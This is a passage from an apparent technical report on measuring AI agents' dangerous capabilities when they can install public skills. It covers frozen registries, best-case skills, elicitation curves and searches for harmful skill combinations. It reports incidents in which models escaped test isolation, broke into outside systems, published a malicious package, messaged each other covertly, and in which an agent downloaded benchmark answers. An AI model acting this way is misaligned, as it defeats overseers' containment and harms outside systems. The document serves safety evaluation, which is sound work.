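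The 38.4% average is also a poor guide to what the public skills could do, because Claude loaded a skill in only 16% of those runs, or about 41 of 252. The average therefore mostly measures Claude's performance without skills again. The result does show that Claude, left to itself, made little use of the registry.

A seventh condition, in which someone picks the best public skills by hand and forces the agent to load them, would have been more useful for a release decision. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* reports the closest comparison, in which carefully selected public skills recovered most of the benefit of the benchmark's own skills.

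### Letting the agent improve what it finds

Liu and colleagues also tested whether agents could repair the skills they found. In one method, the agent read the task and the skills, attempted the task, judged its own attempt without seeing the official checker, and wrote a new set of skills from whatever had helped. It then used the new set in the scored run. The table gives scores before and after this step.

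| Tasks and pool | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench, its own skills in the pool | 40.1% → 48.2% | 33.5% → 26.7% | 26.7% → 30.8% |
| SkillsBench, public skills only | 38.4% → 37.9% | 19.8% → 23.1% | 19.7% → 21.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, public skills only | 61.4% → 65.5% | 50.6% → 56.2% | 44.2% → 49.1% |

The Terminal-Bench row is the most informative for safety testing. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks in programming, system administration and similar work, and its makers did not design it with skills in mind. Claude scored 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with skills it found in the frozen copy and 65.5% after rewriting them. Qwen scored 44.7% without skills, gained nothing from the skills as it found them and gained 4.4 points after rewriting them. An evaluator who tested only the skills as published would have reported that the registry did not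 help Qwen.

One Terminal-Bench task involved splitting a neural network's calculations across several processors. Claude found two relevant skills, neither of which contained the full method. It loaded only one, which lacked a step that the task required, and its solution failed. When Claude rewrote the skills, it took the missing technique from the other one, and the new solution passed every test.

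Some of the gain may have nothing to do with skills, because the agent with skills got a practice attempt at the task before the scored run and the no-skill agent did not. In the earlier notation, b changed along with S. A fairer baseline would also give the no-skill agent a practice attempt and let it keep notes. The distinction matters less to an evaluator estimating how much a user could get out of the agent, since a user can also let it try twice.

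Having the agent improve each skill separately, without knowing the task, took less compute but had mixed results. It raised Claude's Terminal-Bench score from 61.4% to 63.3% but lowered its SkillsBench score with public skills only from 38.4% to 37.4%. Qwen's score on the same SkillsBench tasks rose from 19.7% to 24.6%.

Liu and colleagues think that rewriting multiplies the value of relevant skills but can't make up for their absence. Their evidence is that an AI judge rated the skills the agents found as covering the task better in the two settings where rewriting mostly worked than in the third. The idea is plausible, but three settings are few. If it is right, evaluators can't treat a half-relevant skill in a dangerous domain as harmless just because the agent fails with the published version.

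### Larger libraries and better search tools

Liang and colleagues ran a harder search test. They generated 159 tasks from chains of two to five skills that real authors had published, so each task had a known set of skills and a known order. Eight models searched a pool of more than 2,000 skills. In this part of the test, the models only had to name the skills and arrange them into a workflow, not perform the task.

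The eight agents did badly. On the 82 harder tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, finding every required skill 39% of the time, while MiniMax-M2.7 did so 13% of the time. The best score for arranging the skills correctly was 27%. The scoring was strict, since an agent that found four of five required skills got no credit, and a different set of skills might have worked equally well. But Liang and colleagues also had agents carry out the tasks, and scores fell when the agents had the large library instead of the right skills, especially on the harder tasks.

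Software built for searching skills did much better than the agents on the same pool. SkillRet, one such program, found the complete set for 59% of tasks, against an average of 19% for the agents. The comparison favors SkillRet because it returned ten skills at a time, while the agents picked about four. Still, a user could connect a program like this to an agent in an afternoon, so the agents' results don't show that agents can't make much use of a large registry.

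The same paper presents SkillNet-Fabric, a search system that draws up a shortlist of related skills for a model to read through. Liang and colleagues tested it on 75 tasks with a pool of 79,141 skills. Three models that could choose ten skills from a shortlist of up to 10,000 found the complete set of skills they needed for 58% of tasks on average. The average fell to 38% when they had to choose from the whole pool, even though the pool always contained every skill they needed and the shortlist sometimes didn't.

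On SkillsBench, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 46.3% without skills, 60.7% with the benchmark's own skills and 66.7% with SkillNet-Fabric. The confidence intervals for the last two overlap, and SkillNet-Fabric also writes the agent a plan, which may account for some of the improvement. Even so, the results show how much a score can depend on the search tool when the agent chooses its own skills. Evaluators should treat that tool as part of the harness and name it in the report. They should also use the best one they can get, because an agent that looks safe with a weak search tool may no longer look safe once a user installs a better one.

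### Frozen copies and live registries

Instead of using a snapshot, evaluators can connect the agent to the real registry. A live test includes everything a user would encounter, such as skills published that morning, the registry's own ranking and working web services. But if the score changes between two live tests, the evaluators can't tell whether the model or the registry caused the change. With a snapshot, they can give an old and a new model exactly the same skills. They can also trace a surprising result to the skill that caused it, which its author may have since deleted from the live registry.

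An agent with live access may also find the answers to the test. In July 2026, several OpenAI models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during cybersecurity evaluations, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause. Some agents read the test's published paper and code, from which they could easily work out the expected answers. A score from such a run does not measure how well a model can do the assigned hacking tasks, although the break-in was alarming evidence of what the models could do.

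A frozen copy keeps any solutions that were already in the registry. People publish skills for well-known benchmarks, and a check for exact duplicates won't catch an edited copy of a solution. But before any agent sees the frozen copy, evaluators can search it for task names, distinctive file names and answers. They can also write new tasks after the copy is made. Neither precaution works on a live registry, where someone may post a solution during the test.

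The last difference is containment. Evaluators often turn off a model's safeguards to measure its full ability, which makes an accidental connection dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems because a contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. In a separate case, a model took unauthorized actions on the internet after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one of Anthropic's models uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. An agent that can publish to a registry during a test can harm the registry's users and change what the evaluators are trying to measure.

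Developers have since moved much of this work offline. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now search and browse a stored copy of the web during training. OpenAI made this change after another model got online in September. Anthropic ended live internet access for all its internal evaluations on October 9. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed sandboxed environments, which restrict what a model's code can reach, as its main form of containment during research. These measures mostly concern models still in development, but evaluators of agents with open toolsets face the same problem and can use the same remedy.

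A test that uses a frozen copy of a registry can still leave agents a way to communicate with each other or reach the internet. Before the July incident, OpenAI let models in its sandboxes install software from an internal package service, which is also the obvious way to supply pinned libraries for a snapshot test. Agents used that service to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet. The messages alone would spoil a capability test, because evaluators rely on each run being independent of the others. It would be safer to give every run its own read-only copy of the skills and libraries, on a machine with no outside connection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that breaking into one supporting service should not by itself give a model access to the internet.

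Isolating the test environment from outside networks is expensive and can't be done completely, because evaluators need some outside connections to run and monitor the tests. But they can learn what is new in a live registry without connecting the agent to it. A person or a simple program can download recent skills, and the evaluators can add them to the frozen copy with a new date.

### What filtering leaves out

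A snapshot of a registry is rarely a full copy. Liu and colleagues removed skills without an approved license, which made sense because they wanted to share their collection. But this filter could remove the skills that matter most in a safety test, since somebody who writes a skill for breaking into networks may not attach a license, and a person looking for help with a crime won't check for one. Evaluators who keep their copy private have much less reason to filter by license.

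Quality filters cause a similar problem. Liang and colleagues cut more than 600,000 candidate skills to a little over 500,000. One of their five criteria was safety, which counts against a skill that tells the agent to do something hazardous. Another was whether a skill's code runs in a sandbox, where a skill that depends on an outside service may fail even if it works on the open internet. Untidy skills can matter too. An agent may never find a skill with an empty description, but a person who comes across it can add a description in a minute.

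Evaluators also filter skills when they choose which sites to copy. Liang and colleagues list about 9,000 skills on ClawHub, 71,000 on skills.sh and 261,000 on SkillsMP, so the 34,198 in Liu and colleagues' copy were a modest part of what was public. Many of the others are probably duplicates. But neither group copied skills shared in private forums, where skills for serious misuse seem more likely to circulate than on a site where users can report them.

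The evaluators can measure some of this bias if they download everything before filtering. They can then report how many skills each step removed and search the discarded ones for material in the dangerous domain. If they found 40 such skills among those they kept and 25 among those they rejected for their license, the license filter would have removed more than a third of the relevant skills, and they could put those 25 back for the safety test.

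### Whether to keep malicious skills

Some of the skills that evaluators copy will be harmful to them. Wang and colleagues cite a February 2026 audit in which the security company Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. Snyk found at least one security flaw in 1,467 of them (37%) and a critical one in 534 (13%). Its staff confirmed by hand that 76, or about 2%, carried malicious payloads. If an agent picked five skills at random from such a collection for each of 84 tasks, it would get at least one of the 76 in about 9% of the tasks, or seven or eight of them. But agents don't pick at random, and attackers have good reason to make their skills look popular and useful.

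A "malicious" skill can endanger the person who installs it or help that person harm someone else. Snyk was looking for the first kind, such as skills that steal the installer's passwords, while a capability assessment is mainly concerned with the second. A security scanner may flag both, since code for stealing a password looks much the same whoever the victim is. If evaluators delete everything the scanner flags, they may delete the skills they most need to test.

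Even the password-stealing skills should arguably stay in the copy when the test measures what the agent does when left to choose, because real users will encounter such skills and the agent might install one. But if the test is meant to find the most the agent can do, the malicious code is only a hindrance, because it may crash the run or divert the agent and so lower the score. A competent criminal would delete that code and use the rest of the skill.

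Evaluators should keep one complete archive and make two working copies from it. The copy for testing the agent's own choices should include the malicious skills, and the environment should contain only invented passwords and files, so that nothing of value can be stolen. In the copy for estimating the agent's maximum capability, evaluators should disable the payloads and keep whatever is useful to an attacker. They should assume that both copies still contain undetected malicious code. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their safety check catches only some poisoned skills.

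### What evaluators can conclude from a dated copy

Suppose the evaluators in the worked example made their copy on November 1, 2026, and the agent solved 84 of 200 tasks with skills it chose from that copy. They can report that this model, with this harness, search tool and budget, scored 42% on those tasks when choosing from the November 1 copy. Another team with the same files can check the result. If a different model scores 50% under the same conditions, changes in the registry can't be the reason for the difference, though chance might be.

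They can also treat 42% as a lower bound on the best score the agent could get with that copy, allowing for variation between runs. They can't rule out that a skill in the copy would take the agent past the 60% threshold, because the agent tried only the skills it chose. The result also doesn't cover skills they filtered out or services the frozen environment couldn't reproduce. If the company releases the agent in December, the copy will already be a month out of date.

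With more work, the evaluators could make a stronger claim about the copy. They could search it for every skill relevant to the dangerous domain and force the agent to load each in turn. If there were 300 such skills, testing each with three runs of ten bottleneck tasks would take 9,000 runs, slightly fewer than Li and colleagues ran for SkillsBench. Several of the 300 skills would seem to help purely by chance, so the evaluators would need to repeat the tests on those that seemed to help most.

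If none of them held up, the evaluators could report that they had tested every relevant skill they could find in the copy and that no single skill had greatly improved the agent's results on those ten tasks. With only 30 runs for each skill, they could easily miss a modest improvement, and they would not have tested skills used together. But their claim would not depend on how well this particular agent searches, because it is about the skills themselves.

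## Writing best-case skills to estimate the most an agent could do

Testing every relevant skill in a frozen registry takes thousands of runs and covers only skills published before the freeze. Evaluators can also write their own best-case skills. If these help the agent more than any skill in the registry does, evaluators can use the resulting score as an estimate of the maximum without finding every useful public skill. The estimate may also cover skills published later, provided they help the agent no more than the evaluators' skills do.

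### The inequality behind the method

As before, R is the pool of public skills. Let W be the larger pool of all skills that anyone could write, including those in R. Both pools leave out skills that contain the answers to the test, since one of those could raise any score to 100%. With the model, harness and budget fixed, and c(S) as shorthand for c(m, h, S, b),

c(∅) ≤ highest c(S) for S from R ≤ highest c(S) for S from W

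The three terms are the no-skill score, the maximum with public skills, and the maximum with any skills someone could write. The inequality holds because each pool of skills contains the one before it.

The evaluators' own skills belong to W, so the agent's true score with them can't exceed the last term, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that it exceeds the middle term. The evaluators have to argue separately that their skills beat everything in the registry, and they may be wrong, because a stranger may know the domain better than they do. Even if they are right, the best score they find by searching is only a lower estimate of the last term, and they can't tell how far below it they are.

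*SkillBuffBench* (2026) compares agents that have no skills with agents that have the most relevant skills a person could select, and presents the difference as a bound on what skills can contribute. The difference is a lower bound, since a better skill would increase it.

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how far short of the best possible skills a search can stop. The researchers had an AI agent write and revise skills for 83 SkillsBench tasks, then compared the results with those for the benchmark's own skills, which people had selected. GPT-6 Luna attempted every task five times in the Codex harness.

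| Domain | Tasks | No skills | Benchmark's skills | Agent-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Natural science | 14 | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Media | 9 | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Mathematics | 5 | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| All eight domains | 83 | 45.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

An evaluator who tested only the benchmark's skills would have greatly underestimated the agent in mathematics, and one who tested only the agent-written skills would have concluded that skills didn't help with cybersecurity. Taking the better set in each domain gives about 65% overall, higher than either set achieved alone, though choosing the better set after seeing the results inflates this figure slightly. The agent never solved 19 of the tasks in five attempts, either without skills or with the benchmark's skills, but with agent-written skills it succeeded in 30.5%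 of attempts at them.

### How evaluators write and score a best-case skill

The evaluators need two sets of tasks of the same kind. They develop the skills on one set and don't look at the other, the held-out set, until they have finished. In the worked example, the 200 tasks would be the held-out set, and the evaluators might write another 60 for development.

1. Run the agent on the development tasks without skills and read the logs of the runs that failed.
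2. Work out what the agent lacked in each case, such as a fact, a method, a tool or a habit of checking its work.
3. Write a skill that supplies what was missing, run the development tasks again, and revise the skill.
4. Stop editing, force the agent to load the skill, and run the held-out tasks several times.
5. Report the score together with the effort that went into the skill.

Some failures in the first step will be caused by defective tasks rather than by the agent. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) audited the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and found 28 defective. Repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points. Evaluators who leave such tasks broken will hold the score down, and writing skills to get around them would waste time. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* gives the checklist that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute follow. They run a pilot study,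 fix the most obvious failures, and keep test data out of the development work.

Forced loading matters because an agent may not open a skill that would have helped it, as Liu and colleagues found with Claude. A user can get around this by telling the agent to load the skill.

The third step can overstate what the agent can do, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. Suppose the evaluators run eight identical copies of a skill on 30 tasks, each of which the agent solves half the time. The best copy will score about 63% on average, 13 points above its true level. An evaluator who tries eight versions of a skill and keeps the best will see a similar gain even if none of the edits had any effect.

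Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, tested three programs that optimize skills automatically. Each program edits a skill and keeps the edit if the agent does better on a development set of at most 30 tasks. With a DeepSeek model, two of the programs recorded gains of 3 to 17 points on those sets. On held-out tasks, the sixteen skills that the three programs produced for two models scored an average of 0.1 points above the general-purpose, hand-written skill they had all started from. Zhou and colleagues suggest accepting an edit only if the agent does better with it in two comparisons. In their simulations, this cut the share of worthless edits accepted from 24–41% to 6–17%, but it also rejected some good edits.

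One of the three programs was SkillOpt, whose developers had reported much better results. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that its skills came first or tied for first in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and harness tested, ahead of human-written skills. Zhou and colleagues point out that skill optimizers have mostly shown their gains on short tasks such as answering questions, where a large development set takes few resources. The size of the gain also depends on the starting skill. When two of the programs began with a three-word skill instead of the hand-written one, they raised one model's score on business tasks by 18 to 19 points. The final score was about the same as when they began with the hand-written skill, and only 4 to 6 points above the score with the hand-written skill itself, so most of the gain came from recovering what a competent person had already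 written.

A skill can also fit the development tasks too closely. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) took 21 skills that had improved an agent's score on the tasks used to develop them and tested them on new tasks of the same kind. Five kept the whole gain, thirteen kept part of it and three kept none. One skill had told the agent to create a summary file when the task required one. Changing the instruction to create one every time raised the score on the development tasks by 5 points and lowered the score on the new tasks by 5.

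In a safety test, an overfitted skill may do badly on the held-out tasks and lead evaluators to conclude wrongly that the agent can do little better. Piao and colleagues got better results by keeping only a general guide to writing skills and having the model write a new skill for each task from the task's own files. This beat the best of the older methods by 4.3 to 22.5 points on six benchmarks, although part of the gain may have come from an extra check and one retry, which the other methods did not get. A determined user could do the same for each new job, so evaluators should try it too.

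In a dangerous domain, a good best-case skill is itself dangerous, and it is a small text file that anyone could copy. Evaluators should keep it on the isolated machines where they run the tests, and publish its purpose and a hash of the file, but not its contents. *SkillBuffBench* already describes some of its skills only by purpose, because outside contributors own them. But if the skill is withheld, other researchers can't check the result unless the evaluators give them access.

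### When a skill becomes an answer key

A skill that listed the solutions to all 200 tasks would give the agent a perfect score, which would show only that the skill's author knew the solutions. Li and colleagues call such a skill a "hidden answer key". Few evaluators would write one deliberately, but they can create one gradually by adding a file name or a constant each time they want one more development task to pass.

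People have also done it on purpose. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* lists several cases from its public rankings. One company had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent. Another had uploaded each task's tests along with its agent, which the company said was an accident. The agent ForgeCode begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions, much like a skill. In several runs, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The organizers changed those scores to zero. They now require full logs for every successful run and have an AI judge review them.

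The usual rule is that a skill must serve a whole class of problems. Like SkillsBench, *SkillBuffBench* forbids task-specific answers, file paths and constants, and commands that solve a task directly. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent succeeds using information that the evaluators had not meant it to have and that it would not have in the real situation. This definition helps decide borderline cases. For example, a skill may include a manual on a type of software flaw, because a real attacker could read one, but it must leave out the flaw's location in the particular system under attack, which a real attacker would not be given.

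When a skill goes through many revisions, *SkillRevise* (2026) lets the program that revises it see failed runs and feedback from the checker, which the program needs for diagnosis, but the finished skill may not contain answers, hidden facts about the checker, or shortcuts that would work only once. *SkillRevise* also inspected a sample of finished skills by hand for such material. Inspection will miss some of it, so evaluators also need held-out tasks that the skill's author has never seen.

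A skill can follow all these rules and still include a program that carries out the hardest step. The agent then only has to run the program, and the score mainly measures the programmer's ability. The evaluators can check for this by giving the same skill to a much weaker model. Suppose the weak model solves 5% of the tasks without the skill and 50% with it, while the agent under test solves 54% with it. The skill then supplies nearly all the ability, and withholding the stronger model would barely reduce the danger. If the weak model stays near 5% even with the skill, then using the skill takes a capable agent, and the 54% is much better evidence of the agent's own ability.

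### Having models write the skills

Writing skills by hand is slow, and most automated methods have one model study another's attempts. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a model that performs tasks with a second model, the curator, that manages an initially empty collection of skills. After each task, the curator reads the log of the attempt and adds, edits or deletes skills. The first model can use the updated collection on the next task, but its weights never change.

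The team trained the curator by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The reward gave equal weight to the first model's success at later, related tasks and to whether the curator's edits were valid. It gave much less weight to whether an AI judge rated the skills useful and to whether the collection was much shorter than the logs it came from. Rewarding a short collection discouraged the curator from copying out whole attempts, which would have made the collection more like an answer key.

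The table shows success rates on 140 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The trained and untrained curators were both versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

| Model performing the tasks | No skills | Untrained curator | Gemini 2.5 Pro as curator | Trained curator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 53.1% | 50.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.5% | 59.8% | 63.6% | 68.6% |
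| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.4% | 70.7% | 79.3% | 80.2% |

In a test of moving objects around a simulated house, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost 14 points from skills written by a far smaller model, which had trained by writing skills for Qwen3-8B. Skills written by Gemini, however, helped Qwen3-8B very little. Ouyang and colleagues think that a strong model may write skills that a weak one can't use well. Evaluators who assume that the most capable model available will write the best skills could therefore get too low a score. The task is far from any dangerous capability, and the models are old, but there is no obvious reason why this mismatch would be limited to household tasks.

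Training the curator for ALFWorld took 16 H100 processors about three days, which is more than most individuals would spend. Other methods are much cheaper. Tao and colleagues used about 8.7 million input tokens and 66,000 output tokens to optimize each skill. *AGL-SKILL* (Tsui, Zhang and Yang, 2026) uses no special optimization software. The researchers gave an ordinary coding agent a score to improve and no guidance on how to do it, and the agent beat the published methods for optimizing skills on five benchmarks. If this also works in dangerous domains, a user could get a fairly good skill by asking a coding agent for one.

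All these methods depend on an automatic measure of success, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge. They work well for hacking, because an attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked. A program can't easily check whether a laboratory protocol would succeed, so the best biology skills will probably still come from experts. Evaluators who rely on skills written automatically may therefore fall further short of an agent's maximum in biology than in hacking.

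### Plotting the score against effort

A single best-case score doesn't show whether another week of work would have raised it. Evaluators should therefore save the skill at several stages, score all the saved versions on the held-out tasks at the end, and plot each score against the effort spent up to that stage. Scoring the versions along the way would tempt evaluators to stop at a lucky result.

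Tao and colleagues drew such a curve by varying how many versions of each skill their system could try. The agent passed 12.5% of the time without a skill, 47.5% with one version and 82.5% with the best of eight. The pass rate rose with every doubling and had not leveled off at eight. They ran this part only on tasks where their method was already known to help, so the curve is steeper than it would be on the full benchmark. Even so, an evaluator who stopped after one version would have missed much of what the agent could do on those tasks.

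Effort goes into running the agent as well as preparing it. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measures both for an adversary with a fixed budget, and lists five ways to improve a hacking agent without outside help. Before an attack, the adversary can train the model on its own successes or reorganize the agent's workflow. During the attack, the adversary can allow more attempts, allow more steps in each attempt, or revise the prompt after a failure.

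Wei and colleagues used an open-weight model from 2024 and 36 held-out tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students. The unimproved agent solved 58% of the tasks on one attempt. Each improvement method could use up to eight hours on an H100 processor, which cost less than $36. The best method raised the score to at least 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Part of this gain comes from counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. That is realistic when the attacker can practice on a private copy of the target, but not when a few wrong guesses lock the account. They therefore report the two situations separately.

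They ruled out outside help so that any improvement could be attributed to the model. An agent that can install public skills always has that help, so their result is a low estimate of what an adversary could do with such an agent for the same money. When testing best-case skills, evaluators should follow their advice to keep raising the number of attempts and steps until the score stops improving, and to show that it has stopped. The budget for each task can matter as much as the harness. In *Benchmarks as Software*, moving an OpenAI model from one harness to another lowered its score by up to 29.9 points, and a larger budget closed the gap.

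Older measurements are not a safe guide to how much an agent can still improve. In 2024, METR tested agents based on GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's post-training had raised the score from about 5% to 30%. METR added better prompts, extra tools and a method of choosing among possible actions, which raised it only to 38%, a difference that could have been due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it was hard to improve a model greatly once its developer had trained it competently to act as an agent. Two years later, skills raised scores on SkillsBench by an average of twice METR's 8-point gain. The SkillsBench tasks were different, and people had selected them partly because skills helped with them, but a developer who had allowed 8 points for later improvements would have allowed too little.

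Here is an invented curve for the worked example.

| Hours spent writing skills | Tasks solved (of 200) | Score | Gain from the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 38% | |
| 10 | 92 | 46% | 8 points |
| 20 | 100 | 50% | 4 points |
| 40 | 105 | 52.5% | 2.5 points |
| 80 | 108 | 54% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of effort has added about 60% as much to the score as the one before. If this continues, the score will level off at around 56%, below the 60% threshold. But if each further doubling adds another 1.5 points, the score will reach 60% after 1,280 hours, which is one working week for 32 people. The last gain was only three tasks, so the evaluators can't tell which projection is more accurate. Neither projection allows for a sudden jump, such as the one GPT-4 Turbo made on buffer overflows when the Naptime project gave it a better harness.

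A curve may also flatten because the people or programs writing the skills have stopped finding improvements. The gain of 0.1 points in Zhou and colleagues' study showed only that three optimizers had failed, on average, to improve on one starting skill, but in a test for danger it would have looked like the agent's limit. Evaluators can guard against this mistake by giving the same tasks to a second team or a different program and checking whether the curve starts to rise again.

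### How far above 54% the agent might be

In the worked example, the agent solved 108 of the 200 tasks (54%) with best-case skills. The standard error of a score p on n tasks is √[p(1 − p)/n], which here is 3.5 percentage points, so the two-sided 95% interval runs from about 47% to 61%. The threshold is 60%, so the evaluators can't rule out that the agent's true success rate with the skills they have written is already above it.

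A release decision shouldn't depend on whether the evaluators use a one-sided or a two-sided interval. A developer might argue for a one-sided limit because only the upper end matters here, and the one-sided 95% limit is 59.8%, just under the threshold. If the decision does depend on this choice, the evaluators need more tasks. With the same score, they would need about 270 to bring the upper end of the two-sided interval just below 60%. They should also choose the type of interval before they see the score.

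The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of tasks and the outcomes of runs, not for better skills that nobody has written yet. The agent's true maximum is its true score with the evaluators' skills plus any additional gain from better skills. Testing on more tasks would give a more precise estimate of that score but wouldn't change the additional gain.

### Whether any test can set an upper limit

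Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on a model's abilities, however thorough they are. One reason is that a model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the ability was poorly elicited, and more failed tests don't settle which. Another is that a model can learn from what it reads while working, so one that fails at every part of a dangerous job might succeed if somebody supplied the missing pieces in writing. This second reason applies especially to skills, which are a convenient way to supply those pieces.

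Tests can also fail to give an upper limit because they are too easy. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested, and METR reported that it could not bound the model's capabilities with those tasks. It would have had to build harder ones. METR still concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the general trend in capabilities, some information from Anthropic, and the model's mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions and focusing on the wrong measures of success. These grounds are reasonable, but a good skill might correct some of the mistakes, and METR said that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests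 and information.

The main reply to Barnett and Thiergart is that a developer doesn't need an absolute limit. For misuse by people, the evaluators only need to get more out of the agent than any likely attacker could. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle, but under demanding conditions. The evaluators must be better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses, and they may need advantages the attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to fine-tune it. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could probably outdo amateurs but might not match a hostile state, and they don't believe current evaluations meet the standard.

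In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee argues that companies should train versions of their models to be as good as possible at particular dangerous tasks, then test those versions. Only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and the author found little public evidence that it had followed through. A reader replied that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on the day of release, because people keep building better harnesses for it. People also keep writing better skills after release.

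AISI adjusts its elicitation to the skills, knowledge and resources of different kinds of malicious user, which makes sense if each has to work alone. But public registries let an amateur install an expert's skill, so evaluators have to outdo the best author who might publish something useful, including authors with no bad intentions. Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills across the sources they searched. Many must be copies, and few involve weapons or hacking, but a handful of evaluators with 80 hours can't assume they have thought of everything that so many authors might.

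The evaluators in the worked example could still make the limited claim that people with a given level of expertise, with access to a model without safeguards and to full logs of its failures, spent 80 hours and reached 54%. They could add that they don't expect anyone to publish better skills within, say, three months. They can partly test that forecast by having a second team write skills independently. Suppose that with the second team's skills the agent solves 104 tasks, including nine that it failed with the first team's. A user who had both sets and knew which to use for each task could solve as many as 117, three short of the threshold. Some of those nine may be luck, which the evaluators can check by running them again with both sets. If most of the nine hold up, the first team missed a good deal, and a third team would probably find more.

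## Searching for dangerous combinations of ordinary skills

The evaluators in the worked example got their agent to 54% with skills they wrote themselves, but some set of public skills might do better. They can look for such a set by choosing skills as a hostile user would, for what they make possible together. Many of these would be ordinary skills, such as reading files or querying a database, which a search for skills about hacking or weapons would miss.

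### The selection problem

Evaluators call this adversarial selection. From the public pool R, they want the set S with the highest

c(m, h, S, b), subject to |S| ≤ k and total cost of S ≤ B

The score counts only tasks that test a capability of concern, such as a bottleneck step in building a weapon. The user may install at most k skills, within a total budget B measured in money, hours of setup, or the amount of text the model has to read.

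A real attacker has limits like these, and installing every available skill would not remove them. In *Lost in Implicit Routing* (2026), agents loaded fewer of the skills they needed as researchers added up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. They seldom loaded a similar skill in place of the one they needed.

If the search finds a public set with which the agent solves more than 108 of the 200 tasks, the evaluators' own skills were not the best case. If it finds none, they learn much less, because they can try only a tiny share of the possible sets. The 34,198 skills that Liu and colleagues copied form about 585 million pairs. Running a single task once with every pair, at five minutes a run, would take 5,000 machines more than a year. The same skills form 6.7 trillion sets of three and 3.9 × 10²⁰ sets of five.

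Narrowing the pool to the 300 relevant skills imagined earlier still leaves 44,850 pairs. Running each pair 30 times would take about 1.35 million runs, over 140 times as many as the SkillsBench team made. Narrowing the pool this way would also leave out the ordinary skills.

### Shortcuts through the search

Evaluators can shorten the search by starting from a threat scenario, breaking the harmful job into steps, and looking for skills that help with each. Suppose there are five steps and the evaluators keep four candidate skills for each. Taking one skill per step gives 4⁵ = 1,024 sets. Running each set 30 times takes about 31,000 runs, which a large developer could afford.

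Evaluators should search for each step separately. *Skill-Composer* (2026) points out that the top results for a single query often duplicate each other and leave parts of the job uncovered. Its program splits a request into separate requirements, searches several registries, discards candidates with overlapping abilities, and lists any requirements that no skill meets. The program is for ordinary users, but a safety evaluator could use that list to see which skill a stranger would have to publish to complete a dangerous set.

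*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing pairs from 4,000 public skills for eight kinds of harmful computer activity. Pairs of unmodified skills with complementary functions led to the harmful result in 17.0% of cases, compared with 7.1% for pairs chosen for their relevance to the harmful goal and 3.1% for random pairs.

Some useful skills have no obvious connection to the goal but supply what another skill needs. *HyperAgent* (2026) describes an agent that follows such links between tools. The agent did worse when it chose tools only by their similarity to each subgoal. Following the links for two steps instead of one improved the results, while going further added little and used many more tokens. Evaluators could reasonably follow the links between skills in the same way.

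The order of the skills may matter as well, and five skills can go in 120 orders. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents*, treat the choice of skills, their number and their order as one decision. They trained a small model to take a task and output an ordered list of skills from a library of 196. On SkillsBench, its lists raised the pass rate over using no skills by 23.1 points for GPT-5.2-Codex and 18.2 for Gemini 3 Pro, and they did better than the top three search results. The team built its training data partly from SkillsBench's own combinations, so the model may do less well on unfamiliar jobs. To use this method in a dangerous domain, evaluators would also need examples of successful combinations from that domain, which they may not have.

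Another shortcut is to group skills by function and test one from each group. *Skill Is Not Document* (2026) reduced 95,212 skills from GitHub to 10,246, mainly by removing copies, and sorted those into 40 groups by meaning. Testing one skill from each group would cut the number of possible five-skill combinations from about 9 × 10¹⁷ to 658,008. However, each group holds about 256 skills on average, and the one evaluators pick may lack a script that another contains.

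Discarding combinations that make no sense would save less. When the same researchers drew two skills from one group, their program accepted 56.3% of the pairs as workable, so a filter of this kind would remove fewer than half of them. The program accepted 36.5% of sets of three skills from the same broader theme.

### Why adding one skill at a time can fail

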